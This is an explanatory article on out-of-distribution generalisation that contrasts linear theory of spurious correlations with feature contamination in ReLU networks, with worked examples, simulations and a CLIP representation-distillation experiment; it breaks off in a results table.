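# Out-of-distribution generalisation in linear and non-linear models: where linear theory stops applying

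## What linear models predict about performance under distribution shift

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to predict well on data from a different distribution than its training data. The guarantees of classical learning theory hold only when test and training examples come from the same distribution. Deployed models seldom meet that condition, because cameras, seasons and users change.

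Much of what theorists have proved about performance under distribution shift concerns linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features. Theorists can solve these models by hand. Modern neural networks are not linear, and only some of the conclusions carry over to them, so it helps to state each linear result exactly.

### Distribution shift and the features of an input

Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is the difference between the training and test distributions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes subpopulation shift, in which label frequencies change at test time, from mechanism shift, in which the inputs that go with a given label change. Theorists also use the term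 covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

To measure performance under shift, one first states a set of distributions that the model might face. The OOD risk of a model h is its worst expected loss over that set:

R_OOD(h) = max over D in the set of E[ loss(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives a practical reason for using the worst case rather than an average. Benchmarks usually have three or four training domains, far too few to estimate how likely any new domain is.

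Their running example is a classifier that separates cows from camels. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning it predicts the label in every distribution considered. Everything else in the photograph is a background feature, whose distribution may change between training and test. If most training cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, the colour of the ground is also a spurious feature, meaning a background feature that correlates with the label in training but not reliably at test. Researchers often call a spurious feature a shortcut when models pick it up easily. Overall brightness may well be a background feature without being spurious, since cows and camels can be equally well lit.

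### Why a guarantee needs an assumption about the shift

No training method can guarantee low OOD risk over an unrestricted set of distributions. Suppose the set contains two distributions with the same inputs but every binary label reversed. A classifier with 90% accuracy on one has 10% accuracy on the other, and no classifier can exceed 50% on both.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rule "answer cat for cats" fits these data perfectly, and so does the rule "answer cat for cats if the pixel is red, and dog for cats if it is yellow". The two rules give opposite answers for a cat image with a yellow pixel, and the training data cannot show which rule is right.

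Covariate shift, the assumption that the correct labelling is the same in training and test, is too weak by itself to ensure good test performance. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test data. They considered two further assumptions: that the training and test inputs resemble each other, and that some available classifier has low error on both distributions. They showed that covariate shift combined with only one of these does not suffice. They also showed that the intuitive fix of reweighting the training examples to match the test inputs can help greatly in one task and do great damage in another, even though the learner sees the same input data in both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that covariate shift is redundant once the other two assumptions hold.

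Requiring whole inputs to be similar is demanding, though, and the red-pixel example violates this condition despite seeming harmless. Aaronson and his co-authors therefore use a weaker condition for sparse hypotheses, which depend on at most k of the n input features. They prove that with enough samples, every sparse hypothesis that fits the training data will also have low error at test, provided the two distributions agree on the features that the hypothesis and the true rule use. The distributions may differ arbitrarily on all other features. The number of samples needed grows only with k log n, so adding many irrelevant features increases it only slightly. The distributions must agree on the hypothesis's features as well as the true rule's, because agreement on the true rule's features alone would not exclude the rule with the yellow pixel. A guarantee thus depends on which features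 the trained model uses, and for linear models one can work that out exactly.

### Linear in the input, linear in the parameters

A neural network consists of neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. The commonest textbook choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer of m such neurons computes

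h(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ ReLU(wₘ·x).

A neuron outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative, so the effect of changing one input feature depends on the values of all the others.

Theorists remove this complication in two ways, both called "linear". One is to replace the activation function with the identity, which gives a linear network, f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x, where each W is a matrix of weights. A product of matrices is a matrix, so the network can compute only functions that ordinary linear regression can. Training it is still a nonlinear problem. In the smallest case, f(x) = abx, doubling both parameters a and b quadruples the output, and infinitely many pairs give the same function. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews many results showing that such networks learn some components of a task well before others. The point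 at which training stops can therefore affect the weights, even though the output is always a weighted sum of the input features.

The other way keeps the activation function and simplifies the dependence on the parameters. The model w₁x + w₂x² is a familiar example: it is linear in its parameters and curved in its input. For a network with parameters θ that start at θ₀, one keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion:

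f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Training a network linearised around its starting weights θ₀ amounts to linear regression on fixed features, the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀). The inner product of the gradients at two inputs x and x′ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how training on one input changes the output on the other. Very wide networks with a standard choice of starting weights follow this linear approximation, because each parameter barely moves but the many small movements add up to a large change in the output.

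Simon and colleagues explain that a network's internal representation does not change during training in this regime, so the theory leaves out feature learning, and it often overstates how much data a real network needs. However, they cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models comes close to this regime. Zhao (2026) similarly cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem for this regime may explain why training converges without explaining what features a network learns.

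In a model that is linear in its input, each weight multiplies a feature of the world, such as ground colour. In an NTK model, each weight multiplies a gradient that may depend on both shape and ground colour. Results from linear theory about "features" under distribution shift therefore apply to these gradients, but may not hold for shape and colour separately.

### A least-squares example with two features

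Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a core feature c = y + n₁ and a background feature which, in training, is b = y + n₂. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The model outputs w₁c + w₂b and predicts the sign of the result. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the expected value of (y − w₁c − w₂b)², and setting the derivatives to zero gives

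w₁E[c²] + w₂E[cb] = E[cy]
w₁E[cb] + w₂E[b²] = E[by].

E[c²] and E[b²] equal 2, with 1 from the label and 1 from the noise. The other expectations equal 1. So 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = w₂ = 1/3.

For an example with y = +1, the output is (2 + n₁ + n₂)/3, which has the wrong sign only if n₁ + n₂ falls below −2. The sum of the noise terms has standard deviation √2, so the model is right with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 92%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with the core feature alone would be right with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The background feature therefore adds eight percentage points of accuracy on ID data, so anyone who selects models by ID accuracy will keep it.

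If the background feature's correlation with the label changes sign at test time, so that b = −y + n₂, the label cancels out of the model's output. The output becomes (n₁ + n₂)/3, and accuracy drops to 50%.

If the background feature is instead pure noise in training, b = n₂, then E[cb] and E[by] are both zero. The equations separate, giving a weight of 1/2 for the core feature and 0 for the background feature. Accuracy is 84% and stays there however b changes after training.

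| Background feature at test | Accuracy if b predicted the label in training (weights 1/3, 1/3) | Accuracy if b was noise in training (weights 1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| y + noise | 92% | 84% |
| noise only | 76% | 84% |
| −y + noise | 50% | 84% |
| −2y + noise | 24% | 84% |

If the background feature is sy + n₂ at test, the model that uses it has accuracy Φ((1 + s)/√2). This exceeds 84%, the accuracy without the feature, when s is above roughly 0.41. The feature therefore still helps if the correlation weakens moderately, and a designer who expects nothing worse would be right to keep it.

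### Three lessons

A linear model adds up the contributions of its features. Its output is w₁c + w₂b, where c is the core feature and b is the background, so a given change in b shifts the output by the same amount whatever the value of c. A corrupted background can outweigh the core feature, but it doesn't change the core feature's contribution, w₁c.

Linear theory also implies that a feature gets no weight if it is uncorrelated with both the label and the other features. This holds when the model has an intercept or the features are centred at zero, because the feature's least-squares weight is then its covariance with the label divided by its variance. Otherwise, its weight can be nonzero. Suppose that 75% of the labels are +1 and that b is 1 plus noise of unit variance, unrelated to y. A model without an intercept then gives b a weight of 2/15, because the constant part of b acts as an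 intercept.

The condition about the other features matters more. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give the standard counterexample in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Let one feature be s + d, where s is the signal to recover and d is a disturbance, and let another be d alone. The best weights are 1 and −1, so the model subtracts the disturbance by giving full weight to a feature that carries no information about s. Statisticians call this feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease's prevalence depends on blood pressure and not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model still uses age to correct the reading. A suppressor can do harm under shift, because the model subtracts the wrong quantity if the second feature no longer tracks the disturbance at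 test time. So the lesson holds for background features that are unrelated to both the label and the other features.

When b shifts, the model's output changes by w₂ times the shift. In the example, the output averages 2/3 when y = +1. The sign flip lowers b by 2 on average for these cases, so the output falls by 2 × 1/3, to an average of zero. The rule also covers shifts unrelated to the label. Lowering b by 3 for every test example lowers every output by 1, and the model then gets 24% of the positive examples right and nearly all of the negative ones. The rule gives the change in output directly, but the loss of accuracy also depends on how close the examples were to the boundary.

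### Failure by spurious correlation

A shift in a background feature harms a linear model only if the model gives that feature nonzero weight. Except for suppressors, a feature gets weight only if it correlated with the label in training. By this reasoning, a model that fails under a background shift must have learned a spurious correlation.

In the least-squares example, training gives weight to the spurious feature because the core feature is a noisy predictor of the label and the spurious feature supplies information it lacks. Much of the early theory relied on examples of this kind. But image classifiers fail on cows in the desert even though people can tell a cow from a camel by its shape alone.

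Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, identified regularisation as a further source of reliance on spurious features. In their model, the label depends only on the core features, apart from random noise, but the spurious features correlate with the core ones. On average, plain least squares then learns no dependence on the spurious features, while ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared weights, does. For example, suppose the core and spurious features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the label is the core feature plus noise. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.53 and 0.25, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest ID test loss lies in a range where more regularisation increases reliance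 on the spurious features, so tuning λ for ID performance leads to some reliance on them. They extend the analysis to random-features models, which have a fixed random non-linear layer and train only the output weights. These models are linear in their parameters and behave like ridge regression with a penalty that depends on their size.

To remove every such complication, Nagarajan and colleagues required core features that predict the label perfectly, a spurious feature with only two values, and independence between the core and spurious features given the label. The spurious feature divides the training data into a majority group, where it agrees with the label, and a minority group, where it disagrees. In the simplest version, the core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier that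 keeps the nearest training points as far from its boundary as possible. It ignores the spurious feature here for any p below 1, because any weight on that feature would push the minority points towards the boundary.

Yet max-margin classifiers on features from real images did use the spurious feature, and accuracy fell as its training correlation rose. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to the geometry of the data. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the weights needed to separate the classes with a fixed margin grow with the number of training points. Separating the whole training set by core features alone therefore takes larger weights than separating the small minority group. The solution with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature to handle the majority and relies on core features for the rest. They call this a geometric skew, and they bound the spurious weight above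 and below using the ratio of the weight sizes needed for the minority group and the whole set. With a spurious feature of size 1, the weight approaches 1 as the minority group vanishes. Flipping the feature's sign then reduces a margin of about 1 by 2, which is again the weight times the shift.

They found a second mechanism, which depends on training time. Even on the bare four-point data, gradient descent picks up the spurious feature early, because its first step moves the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, that is 80% of the step taken by the core weight. Later steps would undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the ratio of the spurious to the core contribution decays only like 1/ln t after training time t. To test for this statistical skew in neural networks, they copied the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying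 doesn't change the geometry of the data, but the networks still became more sensitive to shifts in the spurious feature. For linear models on these easy tasks, the two skews account for the failure, because the spurious weight disappears without them.

In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most images in a set of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and label. A ResNet, a standard deep image network, lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when tested only on green images. They explained the loss by a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. The diagnosis could therefore cover even a case that looks like harm from an uncorrelated feature, which linear theory excludes.

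If spurious correlations cause models to fail under distribution shift, a method should find the features whose relation to the label stays constant across training environments and discard the others. Invariant risk minimisation and many later methods are based on this reasoning. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) still calls spurious correlation "a major obstacle to OOD generalization".

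If a model is linear in its input, a feature can harm its performance under shift only if the model gives that feature weight, and the model gives it weight only if it correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues expected deep networks to fail in many other ways on harder tasks. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that the theory behind this "prevailing narrative" mostly covers linear models and neural tangent kernels (NTKs), or else ignores the training process. They describe a failure called feature contamination, which occurs in ReLU networks when the background features are uncorrelated with the label.

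## Learning background features that do not predict the label

Zhang and colleagues constructed a classification task in which linear theory predicts no failure under distribution shift. The core features determine the label, and the background features carry no information about it. The researchers proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer still puts weight on the background features during ordinary training, and that its loss rises when those features shift. A linear network trained on the same data does not learn them.

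### The data

Each input x is a vector in d dimensions. It combines d₀ fixed directions m₁, m₂ and so on, one for each feature, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. To generate an example, one first draws the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One then draws a strength zⱼ between 0 and 1 for each feature, independently of the label and of the other strengths. The input is

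x = Σ y zⱼ mⱼ (over the core features) + Σ zⱼ mⱼ (over the background features).

A core feature points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones. A background feature, such as brightness in the cow and camel example, has the same distribution in both classes. At test time the core strengths keep their distribution, but the background strengths come from the range −1 to 0 instead of the training range of 0 to 1. This is a severe shift because the two ranges share only zero.

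The design rules out several familiar explanations of OOD failure. Background features are not spuriously correlated with the label, because their strengths are independent of y. The input contains enough information to determine the label, because the sum of the core components always has the same sign as y. The input also does not mix core and background features, because their directions are orthogonal and a linear map could remove the background without changing the core features.

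### The network and its update rule

The network has the same form as the ReLU network in the previous section, with hidden weights wₖ and an output weight aₖ for each of its m neurons, and no bias terms. The hidden weights start at small random values. Each output weight is set randomly to +1/m or −1/m and stays fixed, a common simplification in proofs of this kind. About half of the neurons (the positive neurons) can therefore only raise the output, and the rest (the negative neurons) can only lower it.

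Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to minimise the hinge loss, max(1 − y h(x), 0), where y h(x) is the margin. The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, when the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Weight decay also shrinks every hidden weight by a small fraction at each step.

An example with a margin below 1 changes the weights of neuron k by

η aₖ y 1[wₖ·x ≥ 0] x,

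where η is the step size. The bracketed term is a gate, equal to 1 if the neuron is active for this example and 0 if it is silent. Examples with a margin above 1 change nothing.

Along a core direction, the input has the component y zⱼ. For a positive neuron, the update multiplies this by y, which gives y² zⱼ = zⱼ, so examples of both classes increase the core weight. Along a background direction, the component is zⱼ and the update is proportional to y zⱼ, so positive examples increase the background weight and negative examples reduce it. The background weight stays near zero if these effects cancel, which depends on how often the neuron is active for each class.

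### Activation asymmetry

The neuron's own class is the class whose label has the same sign as aₖ. The neuron is active for a share p of the examples in its own class and a share q of those in the other class. Suppose all features have the same mean strength μ, no single feature has much influence on whether the neuron is active, and all margins are still below 1. The average update is proportional to μ(p + q)/2 for a core feature and μ(p − q)/2 for a background feature. The table gives the two rates as multiples of μ.

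| Neuron | p | q | Core rate | Background rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear neuron, always active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU neuron, active for half of each class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU neuron, active mostly for its own class | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| ReLU neuron, active only for its own class | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the background weights grow as fast as the core weights, although the background features are unrelated to the label.

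In their first theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that many neurons end up close to the last row. In this state, which they call activation asymmetry, a neuron is active for most examples of one class and few of the other. The asymmetry begins with the random starting weights. The core part of a neuron's pre-activation changes sign between the classes, so if its average pre-activation is positive for one class, it is often negative for the other. By chance, a constant fraction of the neurons start out more active for their own class, and the proof tracks only these.

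Training then strengthens the initial difference. At each step, a tracked neuron's average pre-activation rises by order ηd₀/m for its own class and falls by order qηd₀/m for the other class. The fall slows as the neuron becomes silent for the other class, because a neuron receives no gradient from examples on which it is silent.

The proof turns averages into probabilities by treating each pre-activation as approximately normal, since it is a sum of many independent terms. A neuron is then active with probability roughly Φ(mean/standard deviation). After about m/(η√d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a constant fraction of the neurons are active for their own class with probability 1 − O(1/√d₀). The probability that they are active for the other class tends to zero as d₀ grows.

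For this argument, Zhang and colleagues assume that core features outnumber background features by a factor of order log d₀. The argument needs this assumption because, for the other class, growing core weights lower the pre-activation while growing background weights raise it. With that many more core features, the pre-activation falls overall.

### How the background weight accumulates

With activation asymmetry in place, the expected update along a background direction is proportional to

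E[ (1[own class] − 1[other class]) × 1[neuron active] × zⱼ ].

The term for the other class nearly vanishes because the neuron is almost never active on that class. The remaining term is positive for every background feature. For a negative neuron, aₖ and y are both negative on its own class, so their product is positive and the background weights grow in the same direction as a positive neuron's. Positive and negative neurons thus acquire core weights of opposite sign but background weights of the same sign, and this accumulation of background weights is called feature contamination.

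Their second theorem describes the weights after about m/(ηd₀) steps. In a constant fraction of the neurons, the core weights, each multiplied by its feature's mean strength, sum to order 1, meaning that the sum stays between two positive constants as d₀ grows. The background weights, summed the same way, also reach order 1 up to logarithmic factors.

Both theorems describe a limit, and convergence to it can be very slow. The proof requires d to be at least of order d₀ to the power 2.01 so that activation asymmetry appears before most of the weight growth. At that minimum, the ratio of the two times is about d₀ to the power −0.005, before logarithmic factors, so d₀ must grow by a factor of 2²⁰⁰ to halve it. The ratio shrinks much faster if d is larger, but for networks of ordinary size the simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

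The theorem includes only weak weight decay, with strength at most of order d₀/m^1.01. This is smaller than the gradient, so the proof can neglect it. Stronger weight decay would probably not solve the problem, because it shrinks every weight by the same proportion. This reduces the background weights without changing their ratio to the core weights.

More data would not help either, because the proof assumes batches so large that the average gradient almost equals its expected value, and the background weights still grow. Feature contamination therefore differs from memorisation, in which a model can associate an irrelevant pattern with a label because the two appeared together in a particular training example. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) proved for random-features and NTK models that this memorisation weakens as the model generalises better, and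 that its extent depends on the activation function.

### A correlation that the input features do not show

Linear theory implies that a feature gains weight only if it correlates with the label. In feature contamination, a neuron gains weight on an input feature zⱼ that is uncorrelated with the label. The rule still holds for the gated feature 1[neuron active] × zⱼ, which is the quantity that the neuron's weights multiply. The gated feature is usually zero for one class and positive for the other, so it correlates strongly with the label.

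The same thing happens with a simple product. Let c = y z be a core component and b a background strength that is independent of y. Then E[yb] = 0, but E[ycb] = E[z]E[b], which is positive whenever b has a positive mean. A model that is linear in the input cannot form the product cb, but a ReLU network can approximate it. If b becomes negative at test time, so does the product's correlation with the label.

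One could therefore describe feature contamination as a spurious correlation in a non-linear combination of features. Zhang and colleagues instead present it as fundamentally different from failure by spurious correlation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature, but it also matters in practice, because someone who checks each background feature for correlation with the label will find nothing wrong with this dataset.

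NTK models, which keep the gates from the random starting weights, could also show some contamination. Many neurons are already somewhat more active for one class at the start, so their gated background features should already correlate with the label. The theorems do not cover this case.

### Why a linear network escapes

Replacing ReLU with the identity function removes the gate, so every neuron responds to every example. The expected update along a background direction is then proportional to E[y zⱼ], which is zero when the classes are balanced and the feature strengths are independent of the label.

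Zhang and colleagues proved that after the same number of steps, every background weight in the linear network is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The random starting weights are also of this order, so training has added almost nothing. The theorem bounds the weights, not the OOD risk. Zhang and colleagues remark that the linear network would also have a small OOD risk, but they omit the proof because it is similar to the one for ReLU networks and simpler.

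### A worked example with two neurons

A two-neuron network makes the effect easy to calculate. It is an illustration constructed for this purpose and does not come from the paper. Let c be the core component, whose sign is the label, and let b be the background feature:

h = ReLU(c + b) − ReLU(b − c).

The first term is a positive neuron and the second is a negative one. Their core weights have opposite signs and their background weights are both +1, which is the pattern the theorem predicts. The table gives the output for a positive example with c = 0.6. The last column uses the same weights with the identity in place of ReLU.

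| b | ReLU(c + b) | ReLU(b − c) | Output with ReLU | Output with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

For a negative example with c = −0.6, every output has the same size and the opposite sign, so at b = 0.5 the output is −1.1. A positive background feature therefore increases the margin of both classes, which no linear model can achieve with a feature that has the same distribution in both. The larger margins lower the loss, so gradient descent gives the feature weight even though it carries no information about the label.

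Suppose b is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in training and the core component stays at ±0.6. If both neurons ignored b, the output would be ±0.6 and the hinge loss would be 0.4. The background weights reduce the average loss to 0.08. If b is uniformly distributed between −1 and 0 at test time, the average loss rises to 0.82, and the output is exactly zero for 40% of examples.

The additive rule of linear models fails here as well. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the output by 0.1 at b = 0, but has no effect at b = −0.7 because both neurons are inactive. The background shift has removed the core feature's contribution to the output, even though the core feature itself did not change.

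With identity activations, the same weights give (c + b) − (b − c) = 2c for any b. The hidden weights contain just as much background weight, but the background parts cancel in the output. Non-linearity therefore matters both during training, when the gates let background weight accumulate, and at prediction time, when they keep the accumulated weights of the positive and negative neurons from cancelling.

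### What the risk theorem establishes

In their third theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that after slightly more training, by a factor of order √(log m), the ReLU network's ID risk tends to zero as the problem grows. Its OOD risk remains of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. To prove the OOD result, they reverse the sign of the background means and show that the network's output falls by an amount of order 1, up to logarithmic factors.

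A fall in output increases the hinge loss only if it takes the margin below 1. An output could fall from 5 to 3 without any loss. The published proof does not spell out this step, but it is plausible because examples stop contributing to the gradient once their margin reaches 1.

The theorem bounds the hinge risk, not the error rate. In the two-neuron example, moving b from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the loss from 0 to 0.9, but the output is 0.1, which still has the correct sign. At worst the output is zero, so the classifier predicts neither label.

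The same reasoning applies to larger networks in which positive neurons have only positive core weights, negative neurons have only negative core weights, and all background weights are positive. For a positive example with negative background features, every term in a negative neuron's pre-activation is negative or zero. No negative neuron can become active, so the shift in the theorem weakens the positive output but cannot push it below zero.

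There are fewer background features than core features, by a factor of order log d₀, so their accumulated weight should be smaller than the core weight by about the same factor. If d₀ is large enough, the shifted background can no longer deactivate the neurons, and the classifier should remain accurate. This is an inference from the paper's scaling assumptions. The theorem's asymptotic setting is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a contaminated network makes.

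A weakened output could still lead to mistakes. An output bias of −0.2 would leave an output of 1.1 positive but make an output of 0.1 negative. A classifier with many classes makes a mistake whenever another class scores higher than the correct one. Contamination could plausibly cause errors in either way, but the theorem does not prove that this happens in networks.

### Simulations

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with 32 core features, 32 background features, an input dimension of 256 and 256 hidden neurons. Each batch contained 1,000 examples, and the step size and weight decay were both 0.001. All feature strengths were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in training, but background strengths were uniformly distributed between −1 and 0 at test time.

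These sizes differ from the theorem's assumptions in two ways. There are as many background features as core features, so contamination does not seem to depend on having more core features. The input dimension is also far below 64^2.01 (about 4,270), although the theorem's condition includes an unspecified constant.

In the classification task, the ReLU network's ID loss quickly approached zero while its OOD loss stayed high. During training, the difference in how often neurons were active for each class grew. In a random sample of ten neurons, each came to have a positive average pre-activation for at most one class. The network's weights increased along both core and background directions. The linear network accumulated no weight along background directions, and its ID and OOD losses both became small.

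In the regression task, the network had to output the strengths of all 32 core features. An ideal solution ignores the background, so this tests whether contamination also occurs when the training target is itself a good representation. Again, the ReLU network accumulated background weight and did badly on shifted data, while the linear network did not accumulate it.

The linear half of that comparison is harder to interpret. If the inputs were the same as in classification, the network would receive y zⱼ and have to output its absolute value, zⱼ, which no linear function of the core features can do. Since the target averages 1/2, a linear network without biases should even be able to reduce its loss by using the positive background features as an intercept. Zhang and colleagues report no such accumulation of background features, so the regression inputs or the network may have differed from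 the classification set-up. Their claim that linear networks reach small losses is also limited to linearly separable tasks.

Further simulations relaxed several assumptions at once. The core features of the two classes came from balls of radius 1 and 2, so no weighted sum of them could separate the classes. Both layers were trainable and had biases, and the optimiser was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Each network used ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), sigmoid or tanh as its activation function. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out at both ends. Background weights accumulated and the OOD loss was large with all four functions.

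This makes it unlikely that contamination is peculiar to ReLU or plain SGD. It does not show that every activation function produces contamination by the same mechanism, because the task changed too. For a smooth activation function, the gate in the update becomes the function's slope at the pre-activation. The slope of tanh is the same at u and −u, so if a neuron's pre-activation is near u for one class and near −u for the other, the two effects on a background weight cancel, as in a linear network. A small positive background weight would even tend to shrink, because it lowers the slope for the neuron's own class.

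The gradient formula therefore suggests that a tanh network without biases would avoid contamination in the original task. In the task with two balls, the background can be useful to a tanh network for another reason. Without an offset, the network's output changes sign whenever all its inputs do, so it cannot measure distance from the origin. Background features with a mean of 1/2 can supply an offset, although biases can too. Training a tanh network on the original task would distinguish this explanation from the one based on the gradient formula.

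### Centring, biases and unbalanced classes

The growth of the background weight depends on the mean of the background features, which is positive in the theorem. The paper does not test what happens when the mean is not positive, but the update rule implies that the updates from the two classes cancel exactly if the strengths are distributed symmetrically around zero, the neuron's pre-activations for the two classes mirror each other, and all margins are below 1.

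Subtracting the mean input from every input, a common preprocessing step, would produce this condition. With balanced classes, the core components average zero over the training set, so the mean input consists only of background features, and subtracting it centres them all. In this data model, centring should remove the main cause of contamination in a network with one hidden layer. It would be less effective in a deep network because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the next layer's inputs positive means again unless the network centres them too.

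Biases are unlikely to have the same effect. A bias is updated like the weight on a background feature that always equals 1, so it can provide some of the growth that raises the margin, but only a small part when there are many background features. For a neuron in the simulated classification task that is active only for its own class, each feature has a mean of 1/2 and contributes to the growth of the average pre-activation in proportion to the square of that mean. The 32 core features contribute 8 units, the 32 background features another 8, and a bias would contribute 1. The AdamW simulations are consistent with this estimate, since those networks had biases and still accumulated background weight.

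Unbalanced classes would weaken the contrast with linear networks, because the cancellation in the linear case requires the two classes to contribute equally. If 75% of examples are positive, the early update along a background direction is proportional to (0.75 − 0.25)μ, half the update for a core feature. The linear network then uses the background as an intercept that favours the majority class, much like the least-squares model without an intercept. Centring the inputs removes this effect. Adding a bias reduces it, although gradient descent at first divides the weight between the bias and the background features.

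In a ReLU network, class imbalance could also turn weak outputs into wrong ones. With 75% positive examples, and with each neuron active only for its own class, the weights of the positive neurons initially grow three times as fast as those of the negative neurons. The two-neuron network would then resemble

h = 0.75 ReLU(c + b) − 0.25 ReLU(b − c).

A negative example with c = −0.6 gets the correct sign for any b between 0 and 1. At b = 1.5, the output is 0.675 − 0.525 = 0.15, so the network misclassifies the example. Later training would reduce the imbalance between the neurons, so this calculation illustrates only an early stage of training. Still, it shows that an upward shift can also be harmful if the two groups of neurons carry unequal background weight.

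### Signs of contamination in deep networks

Activation asymmetry is easy to find in real image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues measured how active the neurons of a trained ResNet-50 and a trained vision transformer were for each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average activation rates were close to zero for most classes and high for only a few. Some asymmetry was already present before training in the later blocks of the ResNet and in every block of the transformer. This fits the theory, in which random starting weights provide the initial difference. But asymmetry alone is weak evidence of contamination, because it can exist before training and because any neuron that helps to distinguish classes must respond to them differently.

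They looked directly for contamination in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They added brick-red padding, uncorrelated with the label, to the training images and trained a ResNet-32. They then visualised what filters in its 31st layer responded to. The visualisations differed clearly in colour from those for a network trained on the original images.

This suggests that a deep network can learn an uninformative background from real images. But the comparison is visual, so it does not measure how much accuracy the network would lose if the padding changed colour. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of lost accuracy in experiments where a network learns to copy the representations of a more robust one.

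## Copying a robust model's representations

A network that learns from labels alone has to find its own internal representation of the images. Zhang and colleagues removed that difficulty by training a network, the student, to reproduce another model's representations on ID images. That model, the teacher, was a large pre-trained model that performs well under distribution shift. On several benchmarks the student matched the teacher's ID accuracy but did much worse on shifted data.

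### The distillation experiment

Most of the teachers were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions. CLIP's image encoder converts an image x into a vector f_T(x). The student encoder f_S had the same architecture but started from random weights. Training minimised the average squared distance between the two vectors,

E‖f_S(x) − f_T(x)‖²,

over the ID training images, a procedure known as representation distillation. Zhang and colleagues then froze both encoders and fitted a linear probe to each, meaning a linear classifier that takes the encoder's vector as its input. The probes learned from labelled ID data and faced both ID and OOD test images.

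Many methods for OOD generalisation add a term to the training loss that is supposed to favour robust representations. When such a method fails, the term may describe the wrong property, or training may not achieve it. These two explanations were hard to tell apart in earlier research. Training a student to imitate CLIP separates them because the target already supports good OOD performance.

### Effective robustness

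Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, so a raw comparison of OOD scores can simply reward the better classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020:

effective robustness of h = OOD accuracy of h − β(ID accuracy of h).

Here β(a) is the OOD accuracy of standard models whose ID accuracy is a, estimated from many models trained on the ID data alone. Suppose standard models with 70% ID accuracy get 24% of shifted images right. A model with the same ID accuracy that gets 39% of shifted images right then has an effective robustness of 15 percentage points, and one that gets 32% right has an effective robustness of 8 points.

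The ImageNet students roughly fit this second profile. On average, they closed about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers. The iWildCam and DomainNet students closed less of it.

### Results

The ImageNet OOD figure averages five test sets: ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected in the same way as the originals), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings) and ImageNet-A (photographs selected because a standard ResNet-50 misclassified them). iWildCam contains animal photographs from camera traps, and its test photographs come from new cameras. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and its test images come from a new hospital. For DomainNet, the students trained on clip art, paintings and photographs in 40 classes and were tested out of distribution on sketches.

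| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, ID | Student, ID | Teacher, OOD | Student, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50 | 70.37 | 69.85 | 39.42 | 31.63 |
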